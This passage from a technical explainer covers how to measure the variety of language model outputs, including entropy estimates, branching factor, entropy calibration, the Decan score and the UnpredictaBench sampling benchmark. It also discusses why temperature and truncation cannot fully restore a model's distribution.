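A researcher who can read token probabilities knows the exact probability of each sampled answer, whereas embeddings use only the answer's text. With these probabilities, a handful of samples can give a useful estimate of the entropy of the output distribution, even if millions of answers are possible.

### Estimating the entropy of whole answers

Entropy is average surprise, so the most direct estimate adds up the surprises of the tokens in each sampled answer and averages the totals:

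H ≈ average over samples of −log P(answer)

Unlike the plug-in estimate, this one uses the model's own probabilities and is right on average for any number of samples.

Another estimate replaces each token's surprise with the entropy of the full next-token distribution at that step:

H ≈ average over samples of Σ H(next token, given the tokens so far)

Suppose three tokens are possible at some step, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Their surprises are 1, 2 and 2 bits, so the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits, or 2.83 effective choices. If an answer consists of ten independent steps like this, its entropy is 15 bits, which is the entropy of 32,768 equally likely strings.

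Adding up the surprises of the drawn tokens gives between 10 and 20 bits for a single answer, with a typical error of 1.6 bits. Adding up the entropies always gives exactly 15 bits, because each entropy averages the surprise over every token that could have been drawn. Statisticians call this kind of averaging Rao-Blackwellization. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) uses it to measure how far apart two models are.

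Summing the entropies at each token usually gives an estimate that varies less between samples than surprise does, but there are exceptions. Suppose a model answers "Paris", "New York" or "New Delhi" with probability one third each. The surprise is 1.58 bits for all three, so a single sample gives the right entropy. The sum of entropies is right only on average, because it is 0.92 bits for "Paris" and 1.92 bits for the other two, which involve a second choice after "New".

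Summing entropies also requires more access than averaging surprises, which needs only the probabilities of the drawn tokens. If a provider lists 20 tokens with a total probability of 0.97 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the missing 0.03 could add between 0.15 and 0.65 bits to the entropy at that step. Both methods require probabilities that reflect the same temperature and truncation as the sampling.

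Both methods measure the entropy of strings, and many of the 32,768 strings may mean the same thing. The entropy of strings equals the entropy of meanings plus the average entropy of the wordings within each meaning. If half of the strings express one story and half express another, the choice of story contributes 1 bit and the wording 14. Semantic entropy, which is calculated after grouping answers by meaning, would be 1 bit.

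### The branching factor

Long answers have more entropy than short ones simply because they involve more choices. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, therefore divide the entropy by the number of tokens N before converting it to an effective number, which they call the branching factor:

B = exp(H / N), with H in nats

A tree that splits into B branches at each of N levels has Bᴺ endpoints. The formula gives the B for which Bᴺ equals the effective number of answers. In the ten-step example with 32,768 strings, B is the tenth root of 32,768, or about 2.83.

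Yang and colleagues sum next-token entropies for short outputs. For long outputs, where computing full distributions takes too much memory, they sum the surprises of the drawn tokens instead. They recommend switching somewhere between 20 and 50 tokens. The switch is reasonable because the difference per token between the two measures shrinks with length. In the example, the average surprise per token typically differs from the entropy of 1.5 bits by 0.16 bits over 10 tokens and by 0.016 bits over 1,000.

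For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the entropy estimate kept rising as the sample size grew from 4 to 64, so the paper treats its branching factors as lower bounds. A plain average of the sampled answers' surprise (negative log probability) has no such bias in theory. But if a few rare answers are far more surprising than the rest, most small samples will miss them and give an estimate that is too low.

#### Effects of training

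The main experiments used Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, with 50 answers per prompt at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The tasks included exam questions, news articles and stories. Base models had branching factors roughly two to five times as high as those of their post-trained versions. At the start of an answer, the difference was sometimes tenfold, with about 12 effective choices for the base model and 1.2 for the post-trained one.

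Yang and colleagues measured published checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model family, on story writing to see which stage of post-training was responsible for the drop in branching factor. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example answers, lowered the branching factor by 42.3%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, lowering it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for SFT.

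In a separate set of checkpoints, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and two methods of preference training each lowered it to 2.17. A version of DPO that keeps collecting preferences on the model's newest answers avoided some of the loss. These results cover only a few training recipes, so they don't support a general ranking of the stages.

Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mostly steers a model, through openings such as "Sure", toward continuations that already vary little in the base model. They had the base version of Llama 3 70B write answers, and let the smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supply one word whenever the base model's top choice had a low probability. The branching factor fell quickly, so a few words are evidently enough to narrow a base model's output. However, the smaller model replaced words exactly where the base model was least certain, which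 may account for part of the fall.

#### Position in the answer

The branching factor usually declined as an answer went on, in both base and post-trained models. It declined even when the prompt was a string of random tokens, so a meaningful topic cannot fully explain the decline. When the researchers replaced the beginning of the model's text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. It also rose after unexpected news in the middle of a task, such as an event that ruined part of a plan.

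Yang and colleagues also cut off answers to exam questions at the 25th or 200th token and had the same model write new endings. Accuracy dropped sharply, and they conclude that the model had become locked into its original path. This conclusion is hard to accept because a new ending drawn under the same settings follows the same distribution as the original, so average accuracy should stay the same. The drop probably comes from another difference in the procedure.

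#### Stability and reasoning

A low branching factor should make a model less sensitive to sampling settings, since there are fewer alternatives to add or remove. When Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and removed the top-p cutoff, accuracy on science questions fell from 78.0% to 63.5% for the base Llama 3 70B, but only from 78.5% to 75.9% for its post-trained version. However, a lower branching factor does not always mean less sensitivity. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek's reasoning had a lower branching factor than the post-trained 70B model (1.23 against 1.28), yet its accuracy fell more, from 66.3% to 59.7%.

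Models trained to reason had lower branching factors than models that answer directly, even when both were compared over the same number of tokens. They may still produce as many different texts, or more, because total entropy also depends on length. A 1,000-token answer with a branching factor of 1.23 has an entropy of 207 nats, compared with 54 nats for a 200-token answer with a branching factor of 1.31.

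The entropy of a reasoning model's full output is also a poor guide to the variety of its final answers. In the earlier example of a model whose reasoning settles on Lisbon, Kyoto or Nairobi, the entropy of the final answer is 1.03 nats, but the entropy of the reasoning and answer together could be 207 nats, most of it irrelevant to the choice of city. Someone who cannot see the reasoning can calculate only the answer's entropy given that reasoning, which is close to zero.

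The branching factor is an average, so two steps with two equally likely options each get the same score as a step with four equally likely options followed by a step with only one. It also depends on how the model divides text into tokens. A model with longer tokens makes fewer choices, each covering more text, so Yang and colleagues compare ratios between base and post-trained versions within a model family instead of raw values across families.

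### Entropy calibration

A branching factor of 3 could be too high or too low, depending on how varied the text ought to be. Entropy calibration uses human writing as the standard. A model is entropy calibrated if the entropy of its own generated text equals its log loss on human text, which is the average surprise it assigns to what people actually wrote:

average of −log P(model's text) = average of −log P(human text)

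P is the model's probability on both sides, and only the source of the text differs. The step with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 has an entropy of 1.5 bits.

| How often people choose each token | Log loss | The model is |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 1.50 bits | Calibrated |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 1.20 bits | Too unpredictable |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.67 bits | Too predictable |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 1.50 bits | Calibrated |

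In the last row, the model is calibrated on average even though people never choose its third token. Entropy calibration is therefore necessary but not sufficient for matching human text.

#### Drift in generated text

The idea began with *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which found that GPT-2 had about 23.7 effective choices per word on human text, based on its log loss, but 61.2 in its own long generations. Three other models showed the same pattern, and the smallest increase was from 28.1 to 34.7. The entropy of the generated text started near the right level and rose as the text grew longer.

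The usual explanation is that errors accumulate. During training, a model predicts the next word of text that a person wrote. During generation, it continues its own text, so one odd word makes the context less similar to the training text and another odd word more likely.

Braverman and colleagues also proved that good next-word prediction gives little protection against drift in the worst case. If a model's log loss is only 0.01 nats per word above the best achievable, their limit on the drift over a 1,000-word text is larger than the highest entropy a next-word distribution can have, so it doesn't rule out any amount of drift. The GPT-2 measurements show that a good deal of drift did occur in practice.

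#### Why larger models barely improve

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested whether the problem goes away as models grow. They used four families of base models, mostly between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters, at temperature 1 without truncation. Each model received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a computer program, and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. They compared each model's entropy per token with its log loss on the human-written versions, using 5,000 examples for each kind of text.

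Entropy was higher than log loss, and the gap grew with length. On Wikipedia articles and stories, it grew about as fast in large models as in small ones. Cao and colleagues summarized the effect of size by fitting a power law, with calibration error proportional to model size raised to some exponent. An exponent of zero would mean that calibration didn't improve with size.

For the two kinds of prose, the exponent was around −0.05 overall and around −0.13 in the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. For code it was about −0.3. With an exponent of −0.10, a tenfold increase in scale removes only about 21% of the error, and reducing the error tenfold takes a ten-billion-fold increase in scale. With an exponent of −0.3, a tenfold increase in scale halves the error, and reducing it tenfold takes an increase of about 2,000-fold.

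Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model of learning. The model stores counts of the tokens in its training data, and its output goes wrong whenever it generates a token that it saw only once. The probability of generating such a token is f₁/n, the fraction of the training data made up of tokens that occur once. This is also the Good-Turing estimate of the total probability of unseen tokens.

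Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the frequency of the word at rank r is proportional to 1/rᵅ. In that case the share of single occurrences shrinks with the amount of data n in proportion to

n^(1/α − 1)

If α is 1, the exponent is zero and more data doesn't help, because new rare words keep turning up as fast as old ones become familiar. Cao and colleagues measured α at 1.11 for stories and 1.5 for code, which predicts exponents of −0.10 and −0.33, both close to the observed values. For Wikipedia, α was 0.92, which predicts that the error would grow slightly with scale, but the error did not grow. Three datasets are too few to establish the theory, but it gives a plausible reason why prose is harder than code.

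#### Too unpredictable, then too predictable

These results seem to conflict with the finding that the branching factor falls over the course of an answer. The most likely explanation is that Yang and colleagues sampled at top-p 0.9, which removes the rare tokens that Cao and colleagues blame for the drift. Their tasks also differed, and neither team tested this explanation by measuring the same texts with and without truncation. Base models can become more predictable as they write at some settings and less predictable at others.

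Truncation, a lower temperature and post-training all reduce entropy, which is how models write long, coherent texts in practice. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning (post-training a model to follow requests) and lowering the temperature also raised log loss on human text. The model became more stable partly by giving less probability to things that people write. In the Qwen2.5 family, the effect of instruction tuning grew with model size, and the largest tuned models went from too unpredictable to too predictable, with entropy below their log loss.

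This pattern did not hold in the Llama 3 family, where instruction tuning appeared to increase the calibration error. Cao and colleagues suspect that a fault in how their software split the text into tokens caused this. The test also requires tuned models to continue articles, stories and programs, so a model that is too predictable on the test is not necessarily too predictable as an assistant.

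Cao and colleagues prove that, in theory, a model's output can be stable without losing variety. Their procedure adjusts the probability of each candidate token according to how much entropy would follow if the model chose it, which would correct the model's entropy without raising log loss. The procedure cannot be run as written because it requires a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every step.

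*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) introduces EPIC, a related, practical method that looks only a few tokens ahead and skips most candidates. With ChatGPT-5 as the judge, its stories beat those from min-p sampling 58% of the time, and they overlapped less in wording. Plain sampling at a temperature of 1.5 gave the least overlap but never won, because the text was mostly gibberish. EPIC also scored 85.4% on school mathematics problems, against 79.3% for always choosing the top token. All the reported percentages are consistent with a test of 82 problems, which would make the lead only five problems.

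### Generated text compared with training data

A base model is trained to match its training data, so that data is a more direct target than human text in general. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) compares models with their training data, using OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, three model families whose training data is public. It takes openings of three to five tokens from the data and compares the two to four tokens that came next with the model's own continuations.

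Their measure uses similarities between texts instead of token probabilities. The data usually contains only one observed continuation for a given opening, so they could not calculate a separate entropy for each one. They pooled 20,000 pairs of openings and continuations, and applied the eigenvalue entropy behind the Vendi score:

score = exp(H(openings and continuations together) − H(openings))

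Subtracting the entropy of the openings is meant to leave only the variety that the continuations add.

| Source of the continuations | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 339 | 263 | 260 |
| Model, sampling without truncation | 297 | 242 | 239 |
| Model, top-p sampling | 287 | 232 | 230 |
| Model, always the top token | 219 | 176 | 179 |

Even without truncation, OLMo's continuations scored 12% below its training data, and those of the other two families scored about 8% below. Repeated evaluations gave almost the same numbers, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap suggests that some narrowing happens before post-training.

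The scores are hard to interpret. A model that always picks the top token has one continuation for each opening, so its true effective number is 1, but OLMo scores 219 in that case. Most of that score must come from openings that the method treats as similar although they lead to different continuations. The ranking of the rows is more informative than their ratios.

The difference in length probably explains much of any apparent conflict between this finding and base models being too unpredictable. Accumulated errors have little effect in the first two to four tokens, so a base model could begin slightly too narrow and become too erratic several hundred tokens later.

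### Scoring text with a second model

Estimating entropy or a branching factor requires probabilities from the model being tested, and most leading closed models no longer provide them. The Decan score, which Khoriaty and colleagues introduced in 2026, needs only the text that model generates. It takes the probabilities from a separate base model, which in most of their experiments was the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B.

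The method relies on the scoring model's ability to pick up patterns from text it has just read. If ten answers are paraphrases, the first nine make the tenth easy to predict. If the answers have little in common, the tenth remains surprising. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Place the prompt and all n answers in one long text, and have the scoring model compute the surprise of each answer given the ones before it.
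2. Divide each surprise by the answer's length in bytes (an English letter takes one byte), and average over many random orderings. The value for the last position is aₙ.
3. Score each answer separately with only the prompt in view, and let h be the average surprise per byte.
4. Multiply aₙ by a plausibility weight, C = 2⁻ʰ.

Decan = C × aₙ

Suppose the answers have an average surprise of 1 bit per byte on their own, so that C is 0.5. If the tenth answer still has a surprise of 0.8 bits per byte after the other nine, the score is 0.40. If the answers are paraphrases and the surprise falls to 0.2, the score is 0.10. Random characters have a surprise of about 7 bits per byte however many come before them, but C is then below 0.01, so the score is about 0.05.

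The weight also limits how high the score can go. If earlier answers never make later ones harder to predict, aₙ cannot exceed h, and h × 2⁻ʰ has a maximum of about 0.53, at h = 1.44 bits per byte. Above 1.44, more unusual writing lowers the score even if the answers have nothing in common.

#### Validation on human-written answers

Khoriaty and colleagues tested the score on the high- and low-diversity sets that Tevet and Berant collected from paid writers. The figures below show how often the score classified a set correctly with the best cutoff.

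| Decan's accuracy | Short prompts | Replies to comments | Story endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sets | 85% | 72% | 72% |
| Wording variety equalized | 79% | 65% | 63% |

Decan detects differences that word counts miss, since it stays above chance when the sets have equally varied wording. But on the full collections of replies and story endings, it did slightly worse than distinct-n, which was right 74% of the time on both. It also trailed sentence embeddings everywhere. A scoring model with 30 billion parameters did not close the gap.

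Even these results may slightly overstate how well the score works, because Khoriaty and colleagues chose the formula after seeing how several candidates performed on the same data. The dramatic endings in the low-diversity sets have the opposite effect, because they put this kind of score at a disadvantage.

#### OLMo-2 across training stages

The team fixed the formula before applying it to four stages of OLMo-2 7B. They drew ten answers per prompt at temperature 1, without truncating the sampling distribution, and cut each prompt's answers to the same length before scoring them. The general instructions came from AlpacaEval, a collection of test requests for assistants, and the other prompts were handwritten ones from NoveltyBench.

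| Training stage | General instructions | NoveltyBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| After SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| After DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| After training on checkable rewards | 0.281 | 0.303 |

The score fell at every stage. SFT accounted for about three-quarters of the total fall on general instructions and nearly two-thirds on NoveltyBench. Using a different measure, Yang and colleagues also found that SFT narrowed the 7-billion-parameter model's output distribution more than DPO did. The last stage had very little effect.

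The size of the first drop needs some caution because the base model received the prompts without the chat format used in later stages, and a base model often continues a request instead of answering it. Ten unrelated continuations would score well for variety even if none helped the user. The base model's score of 0.481 is also close to the ceiling of 0.53.

Cutting answers to equal length also meant dropping 111 of the 300 prompts because each had at least one answer that was too short. The decline remained when the researchers scored the full answers to all 300.

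#### Synthetic failures

Khoriaty and colleagues also constructed sets of ten answers and decided in advance what each set should score. They wanted the highest scores to go to sets with several kinds of coherent answer, such as a recipe, a poem and a piece of code.

| Set of answers | Intended score | GPT-2 as scorer | Qwen2.5-3B as scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | Low | 0.04 | 0.05 |
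| Several kinds, words scrambled | Low | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Several kinds, coherent | High | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Paraphrases of one answer | Low | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Coherent and incoherent answers mixed | Middle | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The mixture of coherent answers and nonsense scored highest with both scoring models. The nonsense kept aₙ high, and the coherent answers kept the average plausibility from falling enough to offset it. With Qwen2.5-3B, scrambled text also scored higher than coherent text. Training a model to maximize this score could therefore reward occasional gibberish.

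The coherent set scored poorly because it contained only a few kinds of answer. By the tenth answer, the scoring model had already processed an example of most kinds and could predict another of the same kind fairly well. The score therefore depends on how many answers the researcher includes, and even a varied model will look repetitive if the set is large enough. Khoriaty and colleagues recommend showing the whole curve of surprise from the first answer to the last. The curve drops steeply at the start if the set repeats one idea and declines more gradually if it contains several.

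## Tests where the correct distribution is known

The correct distribution for rolls of a fair die is known, since each of the six faces should come up one time in six. Random digits and random US states work the same way, with ten and fifty equally likely answers. On these tasks, a researcher can check separately whether a model's answers are valid, how widely they spread, and whether each comes up as often as it should. A test based on riddles can measure variety, but not whether the amount of variety is right, because nobody can list every acceptable riddle or say how often a model should tell each one.

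The prompt has to imply the target distribution. "Name a random US state" implies equal probabilities, at least on the usual reading. A model that usually names California when the prompt is just "Name a US state" has made no mistake, because that prompt doesn't imply equal probabilities.

A model can fail to match even a very simple target distribution. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports 200 separate calls for each of several stated distributions, such as A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. For all five targets that involved any randomness, at least 98% of the answers were the same. Swapping the two probabilities changed the model's usual answer from A to B, so the instruction affected the output, but the model gave the more likely option nearly every time instead of drawing at random. A model that answers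 directly cannot see its answers from earlier calls, so it cannot compensate for them. It can produce a 70/30 split only by giving the two answers probabilities of about 0.7 and 0.3 in every call.

### UnpredictaBench

*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tests language models' output distributions with 448 problems based on 40 probability distributions. GPT-5.4 wrote 398 of the problems and one person wrote the other 50.

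| Type of problem | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution named in words | 159 | Draw from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 18 |
| Situation described in words | 79 | Six parts each have a stated chance of failing; how many fail? |
| Program that samples directly | 80 | Give a possible output of a program that draws a random number |
| Program that samples indirectly | 80 | Give a possible output of a program that combines several draws |
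| Real-world system | 30 | Which of two network packets arrives first? |
| Shuffling | 20 | Shuffle a list of three words |

For each problem, the researchers sent the model 100 independent requests at temperature 1, with reasoning turned off. They used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare its answers with 10,000 draws from the correct distribution.

This test compares cumulative curves. At each value x, a cumulative curve F(x) gives the share of draws that are no larger than x. The test finds the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

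D = max over x of |F_model(x) − F_reference(x)|

Take the earlier example of a simulated die that returns a four half the time:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated die, cumulative | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Fair die, cumulative | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Gap | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0 |

The largest gap is 0.20, at a three. The test converts the gap into a p-value, which is the chance that two samples from the same distribution would differ by at least that much. A model passes a problem if p is at least 0.0001, and its score is the share of problems it passes with N samples each:

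KS@N = (problems with p ≥ 0.0001) / (all problems)

With so low a threshold, a perfect random number generator would fail only about one problem in 10,000.

#### Why more samples make the test stricter

The largest gap that passes is roughly 2.2/√N, which shrinks as N grows because larger samples differ less by chance. The second column below shows this limit, calculated more exactly for small N.

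| N | Largest gap that passes | Nemotron 3 Super | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 | 88.6% | 88.1% | 76.7% |
| 20 | 0.48 | 77.2% | 63.0% | 33.8% |
| 50 | 0.31 | 51.9% | 30.8% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.22 | 32.6% | 15.2% | 4.7% |

Suppose a model always gives the median of a bell curve. Its cumulative curve jumps from 0 to 1 where the correct curve is at 0.5, so the two curves differ by 0.5 there. This model would pass the test with 10 samples and fail with 20. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score falls by more than half between those two sample sizes, as one would expect from a model that often repeats a central value.

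Every model scores 100% at N = 1 because a single answer can't fail the test. Even an answer far outside the correct range has a p-value of about 0.0002, which is above the threshold. Abaskohi and colleagues conclude from the score that every model can give at least one plausible value, but an implausible value would also pass.

The test is still lenient at N = 100. The die that rolls a four half the time would pass more often than not. If the correct split between two outcomes is 80/20, a model that always gives the more common one has a gap of 0.20 and passes, even though its answers never vary. With 1,000 samples, the limit would be about 0.07, and both the die and this model would fail. For shuffled lists, the benchmark checks only which item comes first, so a model could leave the rest of the list in its original order and still pass.

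#### Scores

Despite this leniency, no model passed more than 40% of the problems under the standard settings. The best score at N = 100 was 32.64%, from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. GPT-5.4 scored 15.18% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.7%, while the older GPT-4o scored 23.9%. Qwen-3.5-2B, which has 2 billion parameters, scored 17.67%, although its results for the separate problem types add up to only about 15.5%. The paper also gives two scores for Ministral 3B, 1.35% in the text and 15.41% in a table, so small differences in ranking mean little.

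The models' results also varied by type of problem. Nemotron 3 Super passed about 40% of the problems in words but only 3% of those about real-world systems. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed none of the shuffling problems.

The error seems to come from the token probabilities, not from how the software samples from them. For Llama 3.2 1B, Abaskohi and colleagues calculated each answer's probability directly and compared it with how often the answer appeared in the samples. The probabilities and frequencies agreed closely, but both were far from the target distribution.

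#### Reasoning, lists and newer models

Turning on reasoning, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, helped only slightly. On the problems in words and code, KS@100 rose by 1.0 percentage point for Nemotron 3 Super, 2.3 for Qwen3-32B and 3.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2. It did not change for Qwen3.5-35B, although the numbers in that model's reasoning covered a much wider range than its final answers. At N = 20, the numbers from its reasoning passed 47% of the problems, compared with 17% for its final answers.

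Asking for ten values in one reply made a bigger difference, raising KS@100 from about 35% to 52% for Nemotron 3 Super and from 6% to 24% for OLMo 3 7B, though Llama 3.2 1B did slightly worse. These gains don't show that a request for one value would give a better random draw, because values in one list are not independent, and a list that covers the range more evenly than chance would pass the test more easily.

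The published results stop at models from early 2026, and scores for the leading models of late 2026 don't appear to be available. None of the tested models could run code. A model with a code tool could solve most of these problems by calling a random number generator, but that wouldn't help it pick a random story idea, because there is no list of all possible ideas for a program to draw from.

A small trial suggests that reasoning alone is not enough for newer models either. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, at its default reasoning level, to name a random city. It nearly always answered Valparaíso, Chile.

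It is also unclear how well UnpredictaBench predicts behavior on open-ended prompts. Across seven models, KS@100 correlated at 0.65 with utility on NoveltyBench and at −0.21 with the number of distinct answers. The positive correlation fits the idea that models that sample more accurately also produce more useful variety, but with only seven models it could easily be due to chance.

### Why raising the temperature does not repair the distribution

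Raising the temperature helps correct a narrow distribution, up to a point. On the problems in words and code, Nemotron 3 Super's average score rose from 5% at temperature 0.1 to 34% at 1 and 40% at 1.2, but was no higher at 1.5.

The gaps between logits can be far too large for temperature to fix. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* gives the example of a 14-nat gap between the top two tokens. A 70/30 split needs a gap of only ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 nats, so the temperature would have to be about 14/0.85 = 16.5, but the interface allows a maximum of 2.

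Even if such a temperature were available, it would also raise the probability of every irrelevant token. Suppose 50,000 other tokens have logits 30 below the top token's. At temperature 16.5, each would be about 16% as likely as the top token, so the model would produce one of the two intended answers less than once in 5,000 tries.

#### Validity and diversity

Banayeeanzade and colleagues study this as a trade-off between validity, the share of probability on valid answers, and diversity, which they define as the effective number of valid answers divided by how many valid answers exist:

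diversity = exp(H) / (number of valid answers)

Here H is the entropy, in nats, of the valid answers after rescaling their probabilities to total 1. Suppose we ask a model for a random US state. It names a real state 90% of the time, and its valid answers are as unpredictable as an even choice among five states. Its validity is then 0.9 and its diversity is 5/50 = 0.1. The simulated die from earlier has a validity of 1 and a diversity of about 0.75.

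Two properties of the next-token distribution determine whether a model can do well on both measures. A distribution has order calibration if no invalid token is more probable than a valid one. It has shape calibration if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that begin with it. If the model is asked for a random US state, the first word "New" should have a probability of 4/50 because four states begin with it, while "Texas" should have 1/50. Shape calibration implies order calibration because an invalid token begins no valid answers, so its probability should be zero.

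Truncation works well only if the valid tokens rank above the invalid ones. If the two are mixed, any cutoff will remove some valid tokens or keep some invalid ones.

#### A tree of possible continuations

To check the order of tokens on open-ended prompts, Banayeeanzade and colleagues took prompts from NoveltyBench and partly written answers. They forced the model to continue with each of many candidate tokens, then let it finish by always choosing the most probable token. A second language model scored the completed text on grammar, meaning and overall quality, and the candidate counted as valid if the scores were high enough.

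These are some of the results for a story in which Qwen3.5-35B had already written "In":

| Rank of next token | Opening of the story | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In 2045, the last library | 10 |
| 208 | Ineeded to write a story | 7 |
| 507 | Inebriated by the scent of rain | 10 |
| 35,007 | In Darth Vader's castle | 10 |

A cutoff at rank 100 would exclude "Inebriated", while one at rank 600 would include it along with the misspelled "Ineeded". No cutoff keeps all the good openings without also keeping some bad ones.

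The researchers extended this into a tree by trying 100 candidates at each of three consecutive steps, which makes a million branches. For every possible cutoff, they calculated precision, the share of the remaining tokens that are valid, and recall, the share of valid continuations that the model can still reach. The trade-off worsened at each step. Larger models did slightly better, but recall at 80% precision was low at every size.

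Small losses also compound over a long text. If a cutoff removes 10% of the valid continuations at each of 20 steps, the model can still produce only about 12% of the valid texts.

The tree probably makes the ranking look more disordered than it is. The judge agreed with human labels only 81% of the time, and wrong labels would make valid and invalid tokens look mixed even if the model had ranked them perfectly. A token can also be labeled invalid because the top-token completion went wrong later, even though another completion would have been valid.

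#### What an ideal filter would add

Next, the researchers used the labels as an oracle filter, which relies on information that would not be available in practice. For the first two steps, the filter allowed only tokens labeled valid, and the model then generated the rest of the answer normally. They compared this with ordinary methods tuned for the most diversity while keeping validity at 0.8 or above.

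| Method | Mean embedding distance | Self-BLEU (lower means more varied wording) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle filter | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No truncation | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Changing only two tokens made the answers more varied in meaning, so useful alternatives exist outside the usual cutoffs. But the procedure seems to have drawn evenly from the valid first tokens. If so, it flattened their probabilities as well as removing bad tokens, and some of the gain came from correcting the shape of the distribution rather than the order of the tokens.

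#### Exact results for random digits

Tests that ask for random digits don't need a judge. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked models for sequences of two, three or four digits. There are only 10,000 four-digit sequences, so they could compute the probability of every sequence from the logits and then calculate validity and diversity exactly at each temperature.

With OLMo 3 7B, a few three-digit sequences were orders of magnitude more probable than most others. Raising the temperature made the rare sequences more likely, but it added even more probability to invalid output. The model lost more diversity at a given level of validity as the sequences got longer. The trade-off was even worse when the digits also had to satisfy a condition on their sum.

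To see why, consider a simplified model in which the ten digits have logits 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 0, and 100,000 invalid tokens each have a logit of −10.

| Temperature | Validity, one digit | Effective number of digits | Validity, three digits | Effective number of sequences out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.96% | 2.8 | 99.9% | 23 |
| 1.5 | 87% | 4.1 | 65% | 70 |
| 2 | 25% | 5.3 | 1.6% | 147 |

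At temperature 2, the valid digits are still far from equally likely, but three-quarters of the output for a single digit is already invalid. Each invalid token is unlikely, but the probabilities of all 100,000 add up.

The order is perfect in this example, so a top-k cutoff of 10 combined with a very high temperature would solve the problem. But in practice, the right cutoff changes from step to step. When the model names a random US state, dozens of first tokens are valid, but only four words can follow "New". When Banayeeanzade and colleagues set the cutoff to the number of valid tokens at every step, Llama 3.1 8B reached full validity and full diversity on states. Knowing that number was not enough for digits with a condition on their sum, because the model ranked some invalid digits above valid ones.

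#### A limit on temperature

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also prove a limit on what temperature can do, which applies even if every valid token ranks above every invalid one. They assume that:

- all valid answers have the same length;
- the number of valid next tokens depends only on the position in the answer, not on the tokens chosen before it;
- the valid tokens have the highest ranks;
- each token's probability is a fixed fraction q of the probability of the token ranked just above it, where q can differ between positions.

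Let m be the number of branching steps, which are positions with at least two valid tokens. If validity is at least 1 − ε, then

diversity ≤ exp(−m × c(ε)), where c(ε) approaches ln 2 as ε approaches zero

Suppose a step has two valid tokens. The chance of choosing an invalid token is about q², so q must be 0.1 or less for 99% of choices to be valid. The top token is then at least ten times as likely as the other valid one, and the effective number of choices is at most 1.36 instead of 2. As the required validity approaches 100%, q approaches zero and the effective number of choices approaches 1, so each branching step loses at least half of the possible diversity.

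With near-perfect validity and ten branching steps, the model therefore effectively uses at most about 1/1024 of the valid set. It can still produce the other valid answers, but very rarely. The limit depends heavily on the required validity. At 99% validity, it is about 1/49 for ten steps, and it approaches 1/1024 only when about one answer in a million is invalid.

The limit depends on the assumption of steadily falling probabilities. A model could give each of ten digits a probability of one tenth and every other token almost zero, which would achieve full validity and diversity at temperature 1. Real next-token distributions tend to fall steeply at the top and then have a long tail, so the theorem explains why changing the temperature of existing models gives disappointing results. But it doesn't rule out training a model to have a better distribution.

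### Using a random string

A prompt can also work around the problem. With the random-string method of *String Seed of Thought*, a model asked to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time might add up the string's character codes and answer A if the total ends in 0 to 6 and B if it ends in 7 to 9.

The characters need not be perfectly random, because adding many of their codes averages out the biases. Suppose each character independently has a 70% chance of an odd code. The total of three codes is even 46.8% of the time, and the total of ten 50.005% of the time. Actual characters are not independent, but in the paper's results the randomness still improves as the reasoning gets longer.

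The method comes close to the requested probabilities on highly capable models. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) tested it on smaller models, with up to 27 billion parameters, and found it less reliable. It helped when a model followed the instructions properly, but some models did not, and each answer took many more tokens than a direct reply.

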